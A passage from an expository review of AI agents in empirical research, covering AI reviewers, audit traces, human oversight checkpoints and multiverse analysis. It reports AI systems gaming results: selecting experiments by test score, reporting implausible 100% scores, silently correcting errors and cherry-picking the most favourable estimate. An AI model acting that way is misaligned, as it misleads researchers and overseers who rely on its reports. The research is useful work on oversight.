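They illustrate this with a US health survey from 2017–2018. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and another had to find no association. Both had to use defensible methods. The outcome was a questionnaire score from 0 to 27, where higher means more symptoms.

The first agent reported that the score was 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported a change of +0.0005 per single nanomole (−0.0050 to +0.0060). Multiplying by ten puts the second result on the same scale:

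+0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060

The first agent's estimate of −0.045 lies inside this interval, so the second analysis, which found no evidence of an association, was too imprecise to rule out the one the first agent found. The two verdicts conflict much more than the estimates do. The agents with opposing beliefs about immigration are a better example for Fa and Culjak's argument, because they tended to reach opposite conclusions and reviewers still passed most of the analyses in that experiment.

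The contrast with software is also less sharp than Fa and Culjak suggest. Dong's results show that specifications leave many questions open and that programs can pass the available tests and still be wrong. In scientific software, the tests may also be faulty. Dong cites a 2026 audit of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, in which Hu and colleagues found instructions that contradicted themselves and tests that rejected correct solutions.

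People can refute many empirical claims without new data. The survey's codebook is enough to show that 999,996 is not an income, and Herndon and colleagues needed only the original spreadsheet to undermine the supposed debt threshold. Dong tested this kind of check on 140 small data tables with planted faults, such as mixed units or −999 standing for a missing value. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92, an AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. In one table, somebody had converted only the average atomic radius to another unit, and the AI reviewer noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows.

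Reanalysis is therefore much better at exposing bad claims than at confirming good ones. An association between vitamin D and depression could hold up in every reasonable reanalysis and still arise because people who spend more time outdoors have both more vitamin D and fewer symptoms. A randomised trial could distinguish this explanation from an effect of vitamin D itself. However, analysts can also disagree about the results of an experiment, and Fa and Culjak accept that a single experiment is rarely enough.

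Their practical proposal relies on the fact that reanalysis can refute a claim. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, and they want every claim to come with a record of such attempts.

### How much logs and code help a reviewer

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that transparency helps people or programs find errors. They looked for four failings in two paper-writing systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To keep the systems from relying on remembered results, they invented a task in which a model must learn hidden rules about sequences of coloured shapes.

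The first failing was a poor choice of benchmark, which is a dataset for comparing methods. The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18.0% of the time when given no earlier results, and 47.1% of the time when given the best previous score on each dataset.

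Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, the use of test data during training, by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels. A method without leakage should then score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no sign of leakage in either system, but The AI Scientist v2 still reported scores of 100% in several runs that used the invented or partial datasets mentioned earlier.

They also looked for metric misuse by offering two equally valid measures of accuracy and making one look worse. Neither system systematically chose the measure that looked better. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order of the instructions. When a particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs.

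The clearest failing was selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores within each set, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training and validation results 82.0% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. It chose the one with the worst training and validation results 0% of the time before and 49.0% afterwards.

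For each failing, Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects, half with the failing and half without. An AI reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged them both from the paper alone and from the paper with its logs and code.

| Failing | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
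| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, it was about as likely to flag a sound project as a flawed one. Seeing the record as well made it much more accurate, but it still missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. It missed a third of the cases of after-the-fact selection even though the logs contained the discarded experiments.

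Suppose 20% of 1,000 projects are flawed. By the earlier formula, 19.2% of the projects that pass review would be flawed if the reviewer sees only the paper, and 7.2% if it also sees the logs and code. But the better-informed reviewer would raise 157 correct alarms and 240 false ones, so someone would have to investigate about 400 projects to get the full benefit.

These rates may not apply to ordinary work. The reviewer was told which failing to look for, and Luo and colleagues planted many of the examples of leakage and metric misuse by hand. Natural mismatches may be harder to find. Dong cites a 2026 study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better with the same records.

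The organisation of a trace also affects how well auditors can find errors in it. Queen and colleagues inserted the same number of errors into material from three systems and had the same AI auditors look for them. The auditors did better with traces from DiscoveryAgent, which the team had designed to be audited, than with traces from Kosmos or an ordinary coding agent. They missed some errors because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

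### When a label misdescribes the trace

Few people read thousands of traces, so researchers usually have a program label them, for example as "verified" or "not verified", and report the totals. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested such labels in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time, so they knew which results were false and could see what each agent did with them.

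In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without using the calculator again or mentioning the mistake. The program recorded that the error had not spread, but that the agent had not verified anything, because only repeated calculations counted as verification. The program could also label an agent "verified" for repeating the same calculation while stuck in a loop.

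When people reviewed the labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with agreement of 0.29 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A low verification rate could therefore mean that agents accept wrong results or that they correct them silently. The difference matters because silent correction works only when the model can produce the right answer itself. On chemistry problems, where the models could not derive the stored measurements themselves, none of them re-checked the calculator.

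The finding is a reason to be cautious about other statistics drawn from traces, such as how often agents in the 25,000-run study updated a belief, because an agent may revise a belief without writing it down. But that study's labels agreed well with experts' labels, so Adeniji and colleagues' figure does not apply directly to it.

### AI reviewers and the published literature

AI reviewers have improved quickly on some tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often models found errors in policy evaluation research. In early 2025, models caught about 30% of the errors. In February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in cases with a single error.

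A high catch rate is less useful if the reviewer also objects to sound work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an older model to assess false findings, so there is no matching false alarm rate for the 99% catch rate. Dong cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If 200 of 1,000 scripts were flawed, such a reviewer would flag nearly all of those 200, along with 136 to 400 of the 800 correct ones.

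The wording of the task can change both the share of errors a reviewer catches and the share of correct work it flags. Dong asked an automated reviewer to assess single steps of larger scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the reviewer caught 87.7% of the faulty steps but also flagged 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step itself, it caught 72.8% of the faulty steps and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

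AI reviewers have found real errors in published work. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five, including a faulty proof in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-authored. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts evaluated AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and praised several for examining the code and finding discrepancies. One AI reviewer pointed out that a program might not detect certain genetic sequences as its paper described.

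A larger project in astrophysics was much less reliable. Its creator announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of the roughly 50,000 papers were screened only superficially, for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that received a closer look, which would mean an average of more than one major error per paper. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the reported errors for Durrett. The first was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error.

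Castillo-Ramirez had only five flags to check, all in familiar research areas. Nobody has checked all 872 in the same way, so the true share of false alarms is unknown. Checking is even harder if a reviewer doesn't share its own work. In autumn 2026, an anonymous author used two AI agents to re-examine research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and used a third to check the results. Kelkar (2026) notes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the anonymous author published a list of alleged problems but no data or code, so outsiders could not check the re-examination.

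## At which decision points does human oversight improve an analysis?

A person working with an AI analyst can step in long before the report is finished. The table lists six points where this is possible, what the person must know at each, and a mistake that this knowledge could expose.

| Decision point | What the person must know | A mistake this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question and estimand | What the answer is for | Agents count trading volume in dollars or in shares and find opposite trends |
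| Data exclusions | How the study collected and coded its data | An agent treats 999,996, a code for "no answer", as an income |
| Model choice | Which assumptions fit the data and which variables to leave out | A script includes the number of injections although the plan excludes it |
| Reading of the results | Which values are plausible | An agent estimates that a share more than doubles every year |
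| Verdict | Which results count as support, settled beforehand | An agent declares a hypothesis supported on weak estimates |
| Release | How many analyses the agent ran and how it chose one | A user runs an agent 20 times and passes on the best report |

No experiment seems to have directly compared human intervention at these six points. The evidence for each comes from studies with other aims, and it is much stronger for some points than for others.

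### Before the results

A precise question removes some disagreement between AI agents. Gao and Xiao's agents agreed about the quoted spread, which the instructions defined, but not about trading volume, which the instructions left undefined. Only someone who knows how the answer will be used can choose whether to measure volume in dollars or shares. Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs, however, still diverged after the researchers told them exactly what to estimate.

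The evidence on exclusions is indirect. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce social science results from a paper's text and data, without its code. Many of the mismatches arose because the paper did not fully specify how to code a variable, which records to filter out or how to estimate the model. If a person makes these choices, the agent does not have to guess, but the person still has to make them correctly. Some checks of exclusions are quick. In the eye study, anyone who knew how many eyes should remain after the exclusions could have seen that 184 were missing.

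The most direct evidence on model choice is old. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) presents data-to-paper, a system that used ChatGPT models to turn an annotated dataset into a complete paper in 17 steps. The system could run on its own, or a person could comment on the work along the way.

On autopilot, the system did well with simple goals. It wrote ten papers on questions of its own choosing, and eight had a correct analysis with only minor flaws in wording. In ten attempts to reproduce a study of a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit, it reached the right conclusions eight times. Comparing several machine-learning models that predict how deep to place a breathing tube in a child was harder. With the original, broad goal, 90% of the runs contained major errors, compared with 10% to 20% when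 the researchers asked for fewer models.

Two or three one-sentence comments per run, mostly at the step where the system wrote its code, were enough for it to produce accurate papers even for the harder goal. This result rests on only three papers, and the developers could compare them with a published study, which someone with a new question would not have. The error rates are also weak evidence about current models. Still, a comment on the code comes early enough to keep a mistake out of later steps. Such a comment would not have helped with the neonatal study, where all ten analyses were correct and the errors were in the interpretation.

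### Reading the results

The most detailed record of a person reading results alongside agents is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026). It describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, at an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist instructed a lead agent, which passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.8. The team mapped films of tiny particles to find out how the particles were arranged.

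Afterwards, an auditing system that used Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed every message and identified who introduced each error and who caught it first.

| Session | Specialist agents' errors that the human caught | Lead agent's errors that the human caught | Human's errors that agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 8 of 9 |
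| 3 | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) | 7 of 7 |

The table counts only errors that somebody caught, and credit goes to whoever caught each one first. If an agent spotted an error a minute before the scientist would have, the agent got the credit. Errors that nobody noticed are left out, so the percentages are not catch rates. They do not show that the scientist missed 88% of the specialists' errors in the first two sessions.

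The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten, or saying there were no data yet when the files were already on disk. Agents found these by checking files and calibration data.

The scientist mostly caught errors by looking at plots and asking whether they made physical sense. In the third session, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted toward one arrangement of particles instead of the intended one, and that the analysis had fitted orientations where there was no real signal. Another time, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found a fault in the code that kept the correct setting from having any effect, which a check of the settings could not reveal.

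Luthra and colleagues suggest leaving routine checks to conventional software, accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and judgement calls. That fits their observations, which cover only one scientist at one instrument. The audit is also imperfect, since of its accounts of each correction, one OpenAI model confirmed 84% on re-examination and another confirmed 79%. No session ran without the scientist, so nobody knows how many of the errors the scientist caught would eventually have been caught by the agents.

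There is even less evidence about the last two decision points. Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment shows that a verdict can change while the estimates stay nearly the same. Someone who compared the verdict with the estimates could catch the problem, but nobody tested whether readers do. At release, programs can match numbers to output files better than a tired reader can. A person is needed mainly to check what the files may not contain, such as how many other runs were done and whether the evidence is strong enough for its intended use.

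### A randomised trial of human and AI teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested human involvement with a randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, which PNAS accepted for publication. They assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

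The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. The remaining 35 teams, which were AI-led, had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the data and code themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average time to reproduction | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
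| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74), after adjusting for differences between teams and events. A major error was one that could affect the claims of the article being checked, such as a wrongly defined outcome variable. The two groups were about equal on reproduction and robustness checks.

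The disadvantage is less clear when measured by the share of known errors each team missed. Estimates by Brodeur and colleagues imply that even human-only teams missed about 78%, compared with 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams is well within the margin of error.

The trial counted errors and did not measure attention, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people less vigilant. Among AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors, the opposite of what one would expect if reliance on it were the problem. This difference could be due to chance, or more motivated teams may have done more of everything. Time spent on prompting may have left less time for reading code. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have felt less responsible when an AI was involved. In focus groups the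 following year, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although their teams had been no faster.

The 37% for AI-led teams is out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python but not Stata or R, the languages of the original code. If ChatGPT failed to run an analysis, the team had to run ChatGPT's code on its own computer without being able to look at the data. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on what AI could do. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers with no human help. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers.

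### Is the loss of vigilance out of date too?

A better model does not make its user more attentive, and people still miss many errors in recent studies. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They flagged larger errors more often, at 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If 20% of all ratings were wrong, 13.5% of the ratings these experts approved would still be wrong.

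*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing a coding agent in 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. To succeed, they had to notice the defect, get it corrected and verify the new version. Some failed even after seeing evidence that revealed the defect. Participants did better in the second round, which suggests that people can learn to oversee an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people reading an agent's log overlooked small errors with large effects.

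None of these studies had a comparison group that worked without AI. They show that people miss a lot when they check an AI's work, but not that the AI caused them to miss it. To find out, someone would have to repeat Brodeur and colleagues' trial with current agents.

Even if the loss of vigilance persists, its cost has changed because agents now find many errors themselves. Suppose that a person working alone catches 20% of errors, and that working with an agent lowers this to 10%. If the agent catches 80% and the two miss errors independently, together they catch

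1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 82%

This is far better than the person did alone. But the agent cannot detect some errors, for instance because they depend on a codebook it never received. The catch rate for those errors has fallen from 20% to 10%, and they are the main reason to involve a person.

### How software developers oversee agents

Software developers have more experience of overseeing agents than most data analysts do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025. The developers did most of their oversight before or after the agent's run and rarely watched it work. Beforehand, they restricted what the agent could do, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the code.

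*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the run because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors. The interviews suggest that this is hard. One developer said that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given the right context, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Splitting the work into small tasks is a compromise, because a person can check the work after each task without watching continuously.

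Developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work at the end. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they read the plan instead of the code. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. The eye study and Dong's hidden tests show how the first two shortcuts can fail. After each correction, developers also had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

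Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line of the code and finding that it looked legitimate. The same could easily happen in data analysis, where the people who most need an agent's help with statistics are the least able to judge its choice of model.

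Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They studied only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. But the developers were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so people with less expertise probably find oversight harder.

### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a person or a program approves the next step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that checkpoints belong before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where other people will bear the effects. Asking for approval at every step tires people and leads them to click through out of habit.

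Public descriptions of agents rarely make such checkpoints clear. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents about agent systems. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 of 63 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 of 63 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 of 63 |
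| Independence of whoever checks the work | 4 of 63 |
| Means of undoing or repairing an action | 2 of 63 |

Another 40 documents described checkpoints only partially, for example by promising human review without saying when it would happen. One person did the main coding, and the audit covers what the documents disclose, so some systems may have better controls than their documents suggest. Also, many of the papers were about something else. Even so, a buyer would usually find less information about where a person could stop an agent than about the agent's logs.

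An agent can easily reverse most steps in a data analysis by running the script again, but an analyst cannot undo seeing the results. Once the analyst knows which specification gives the wanted answer, that knowledge can influence later choices of exclusions or model, and bias can build up from one round to the next. A checkpoint just before the first estimates would let a person approve the question, exclusions and model without knowing which answer those choices favour. The other obvious place for a checkpoint is just before release, since a retraction does not reach everyone who read the original.

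A checkpoint also needs an independent source of evidence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may share its blind spots. At the exclusions step, for instance, the reviewer should have the codebook and a count of the rows removed by each rule, not just the agent's statement that it cleaned the data.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

Many critics doubt that human approval achieves much. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) identified a cause. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises it, automation leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding their skill at it.

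Better agents could make monitoring harder, because reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to stay alert. When 20% of reports are wrong, a reviewer finds an error in one of every five on average, but when only 1% are wrong, the reviewer may approve a hundred sound reports before seeing a bad one.

Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the content. A quick "yes" isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the reviewer may have thought hard beforehand. An organisation could test for rubber stamps by occasionally planting a faulty analysis. If reviewers approve faulty analyses as often as sound ones, the sign-off is a formality.

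One reply to the objection is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows why the order matters. 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the influence of an answer already on the screen but did not eliminate it. In a similar experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

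One of the effective but unpopular designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested had people decide before seeing the AI's answer. In a data analysis, the reviewer could write down how many rows should remain after the exclusions and what range of estimates would be plausible, then read the table of estimates and reach a verdict before reading the agent's conclusion. The reviewer should not share these expectations with the agent, because they can influence its search. The reviewer may also examine surprising results harshly and let expected ones through, as the agents with opposing beliefs did.

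Another reply is to fix the decision rule in advance. If the rule requires four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, the reviewer only has to count them, and approving a result that fails the rule is plainly a mistake. Even a strict rule can prove unsuitable once the data arrive, so the analyst needs a way to depart from it openly and explain why.

Lumbroso extends this idea to every important choice and wants the agent to record what would have reversed each one. An agent might record that it used the median income because a few very large values distorted the mean, and that it would have used the mean otherwise. A second reader uses the record to predict what the agent would do if those values were absent. The same model then runs from scratch, once on the original task and once on the altered one, and the reader checks whether the prediction holds. A mismatch shows the reviewer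 where to look, but it doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, because the model may be inconsistent. Lumbroso gives examples of the approach but no controlled test.

The third reply is to check fewer points more deeply. Whether this works depends on where the errors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has 30 minutes for an analysis with 30 choices. Spending a minute on each catches 10% of the serious errors, while spending ten minutes on a choice catches 80% of the errors there. If errors are spread evenly, checking three choices deeply catches only

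(3 / 30) × 0.80 = 8%

of them, slightly less than the quick review. If half of the serious errors occur at those three choices, it catches 40%. Deep checking is better whenever the chosen points contain more than 12.5% of the serious errors, since 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10. For trading volume in Gao and Xiao's experiment, a reviewer who examined only the choice between dollars and shares would have learned most of what mattered. For market efficiency, the reviewer would have had to look at several choices.

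These replies address attention more than the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A reviewer cannot judge an exclusion or a model without knowing how to make one. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already found code harder to understand when they had not written it. Reviewers may need to keep doing some analyses themselves, even when an agent could do them faster.

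## Can a report show how far its conclusion depends on the analyst's choices?

Most empirical papers include some robustness checks, but the authors decide which choices to vary, so readers cannot tell how other changes would have affected the result. The checks they report can also be unreliable. Gao and Xiao had AI agents reassess ten papers from a leading management journal and found that five contained an assurance contradicted by the paper's own data. In one, the authors wrote that a stricter way of calculating standard errors made no difference, but every main result lost statistical significance under that method.

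A multiverse analysis runs all or many of the defensible specifications and reports all the results. Statisticians proposed this before AI agents existed, but it took more work than most research teams could manage. Gao and Xiao's reassessments using agents cost between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time.

### From a list of choices to a grid of results

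Gao and Xiao's procedure gives each task to a separate agent, so that no agent checks its own work:

1. An agent recomputes the paper's main estimate. The process stops if the numbers don't match.
2. A second agent reads the data and code and lists every option a researcher might consider at each fork, including options it suspects are wrong.
3. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test. It does this before any alternative estimate exists, so it cannot favour options for their results.
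4. A fourth agent writes and runs a program that combines the valid options at the four to eight most important forks.
5. A fifth agent checks the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.

A valid option must measure the quantity the paper makes a claim about, must suit the study's design, and must not duplicate another option. Across the ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 of them valid. The resulting grids contained 1,755 estimates. A specification "survives" if its estimate has the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.05 on the chosen test.

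The check on the program found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones. In one case, an agent had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. The real effect had contaminated the test, but the test would still have produced plausible numbers.

### Paper C

Gao and Xiao do not name the papers. Paper C compared places that received a treatment with similar places that did not, and found an effect with a p-value below 0.001. Of the 176 alternative specifications, 95% gave an effect in the same direction, but only six (3%) survived.

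The median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, but the standard errors had also grown. The treatment applied to whole geographic areas, but the authors had calculated their standard errors as if smaller units within an area were independent of one another.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Take ten areas with 100 shops each, and let the errors of any two shops in an area have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for analysts who share errors applies to shops too, so the variance of an area's average is

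1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

times what it would be if the shops were independent. The standard error is √10.9 = 3.3 times as large. An estimate that seemed to be 5 standard errors from zero is really only 1.5 away, and its p-value rises from far below 0.001 to about 0.13. In Paper C, the p-value of the authors' own specification rose to 0.150. It rose to 0.305 with randomisation inference, which compares the estimate with those from other ways the treatment could have fallen across the areas.

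These results don't rule out a treatment effect. But the 95% agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 176 specifications use the same data. If the treated areas did better by chance, nearly every specification would find a positive effect.

### How much the verdict depends on the model

Claude models did the original assessments. Gao and Xiao then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeat the whole procedure without seeing the first results. The table omits Paper F, for which the second assessment covered only a secondary analysis.

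| Paper | Same direction as published, Claude | Survived, Claude | Survived, GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The published results mostly kept their direction but often lost significance, and the two models differed widely on individual papers. Gao and Xiao count six of the ten overall verdicts as agreeing. That count involves some judgement, because it includes Paper J, where survival was 47% in one assessment and 0% in the other. They count Paper J as agreement because the Claude agents doubted the result too. Of the 91 surviving specifications, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment took place.

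On Papers A, D and H, the models disagreed about which significance test was valid. For Paper H, a study with random assignment, the Claude agents chose randomisation inference, and no specification survived. GPT-5.6-Sol chose a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulating new samples from the data. GPT-6 Astra also preferred the bootstrap for Paper H, but approved none of the available tests for Papers A and D. Rating the options before seeing the estimates prevents one kind of bias, but it doesn't establish which rating is right.

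The survival rate also depends on how many options the grid contains. In Paper A, 58% of specifications survived with the authors' definition of the outcome and 2% with the alternative, for an average of 30%. Adding a third definition that also gave 2% would lower the average to about 21% without any new evidence against the paper. The survival rate is therefore not the probability that a conclusion is true. The contrast between 58% and 2% is more useful, because readers can see from it which choice they have to accept to believe the result.

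These ten papers are also a poor guide to published research in general. Gao and Xiao drew five at random from a single year and picked the other five themselves. To protect the original authors, they keep the full assessments confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Where a result falls among other analyses

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that an analysis path chosen at random from a set of acceptable ones gives a claim at least as extreme as a given reported one. They estimate it with Agentic Bootstrap, in which AI agents with opposing and neutral personas analyse the same data many times and log every specification they try. A reviewing agent removes specifications with serious errors, and the rest form the comparison set.

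Suppose that the set contains 200 analyses and that six of them give an estimate at least as negative as the reported one. The one-sided m-value is

6 / 200 = 0.03

Miao and colleagues normally double the smaller tail, as in a two-sided significance test, which gives 0.06 here.

An m-value measures how often other acceptable analyses of the same data would produce a result as extreme as the one reported. This differs from a p-value, which measures how often new data, analyzed the same way, would produce such a result if there were no effect. If both are small, the result is statistically significant, but most other acceptable analyses would not have produced anything so extreme.

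For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced 4,392 acceptable specifications for about $100. Miao and colleagues compared them with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been drawn at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

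Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but it could also arise because people and agents use different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and an honest analysis by an unfamiliar method can easily fall in the tail. A small m-value isn't evidence of a mistake either, because if most agents overlook a confounder, the one analysis that adjusts for it properly may look extreme.

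Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which personas are included in the comparison set. In the example above, adding 50 analyses by agents with an extreme anti-immigration persona might add 20 more estimates at least as negative as the reported one. The two-sided m-value would then rise from 0.06 to 2 × 26/250 = 0.21, even though the data and the reported analysis stayed the same.

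Personas may also no longer produce varied analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found a gap of 4.5 between the average Z statistics of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with opposing personas. (The original paper's text gives a gap of 5.7, but they note that one of its figures implies 4.2.) With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gaps were 0.4 and 0.2, in the opposite direction to the one the personas favored. A comparison set built with these models might be narrower, which would make more human results look extreme.

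### Rerunning the agent on parts of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues use the name "selective replay" for their method of correcting a p-value by rerunning the agent on subsamples. Let u be the reported p-value, so that a subsample is favourable if the agent's script gives u or lower on it. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

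u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

If there is no effect, a share u of datasets will look favourable by chance. The numerator is the probability that a dataset looks favourable and the agent chooses this analysis. The denominator is the probability that the agent chooses this analysis, whether or not the dataset looks favourable.

In one test, the prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted "the most compelling finding" for a policy brief. GPT-6-Luna estimated the effect of immigration on six attitudes to welfare. All six estimates were negative, and it reported the clearest one, on support for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. Gunsilius and colleagues then restarted it on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so a₁ = 0.158 and a₀ = 0.064. The corrected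 p-value is

(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The result remained significant, but the evidence was weaker than the agent had reported.

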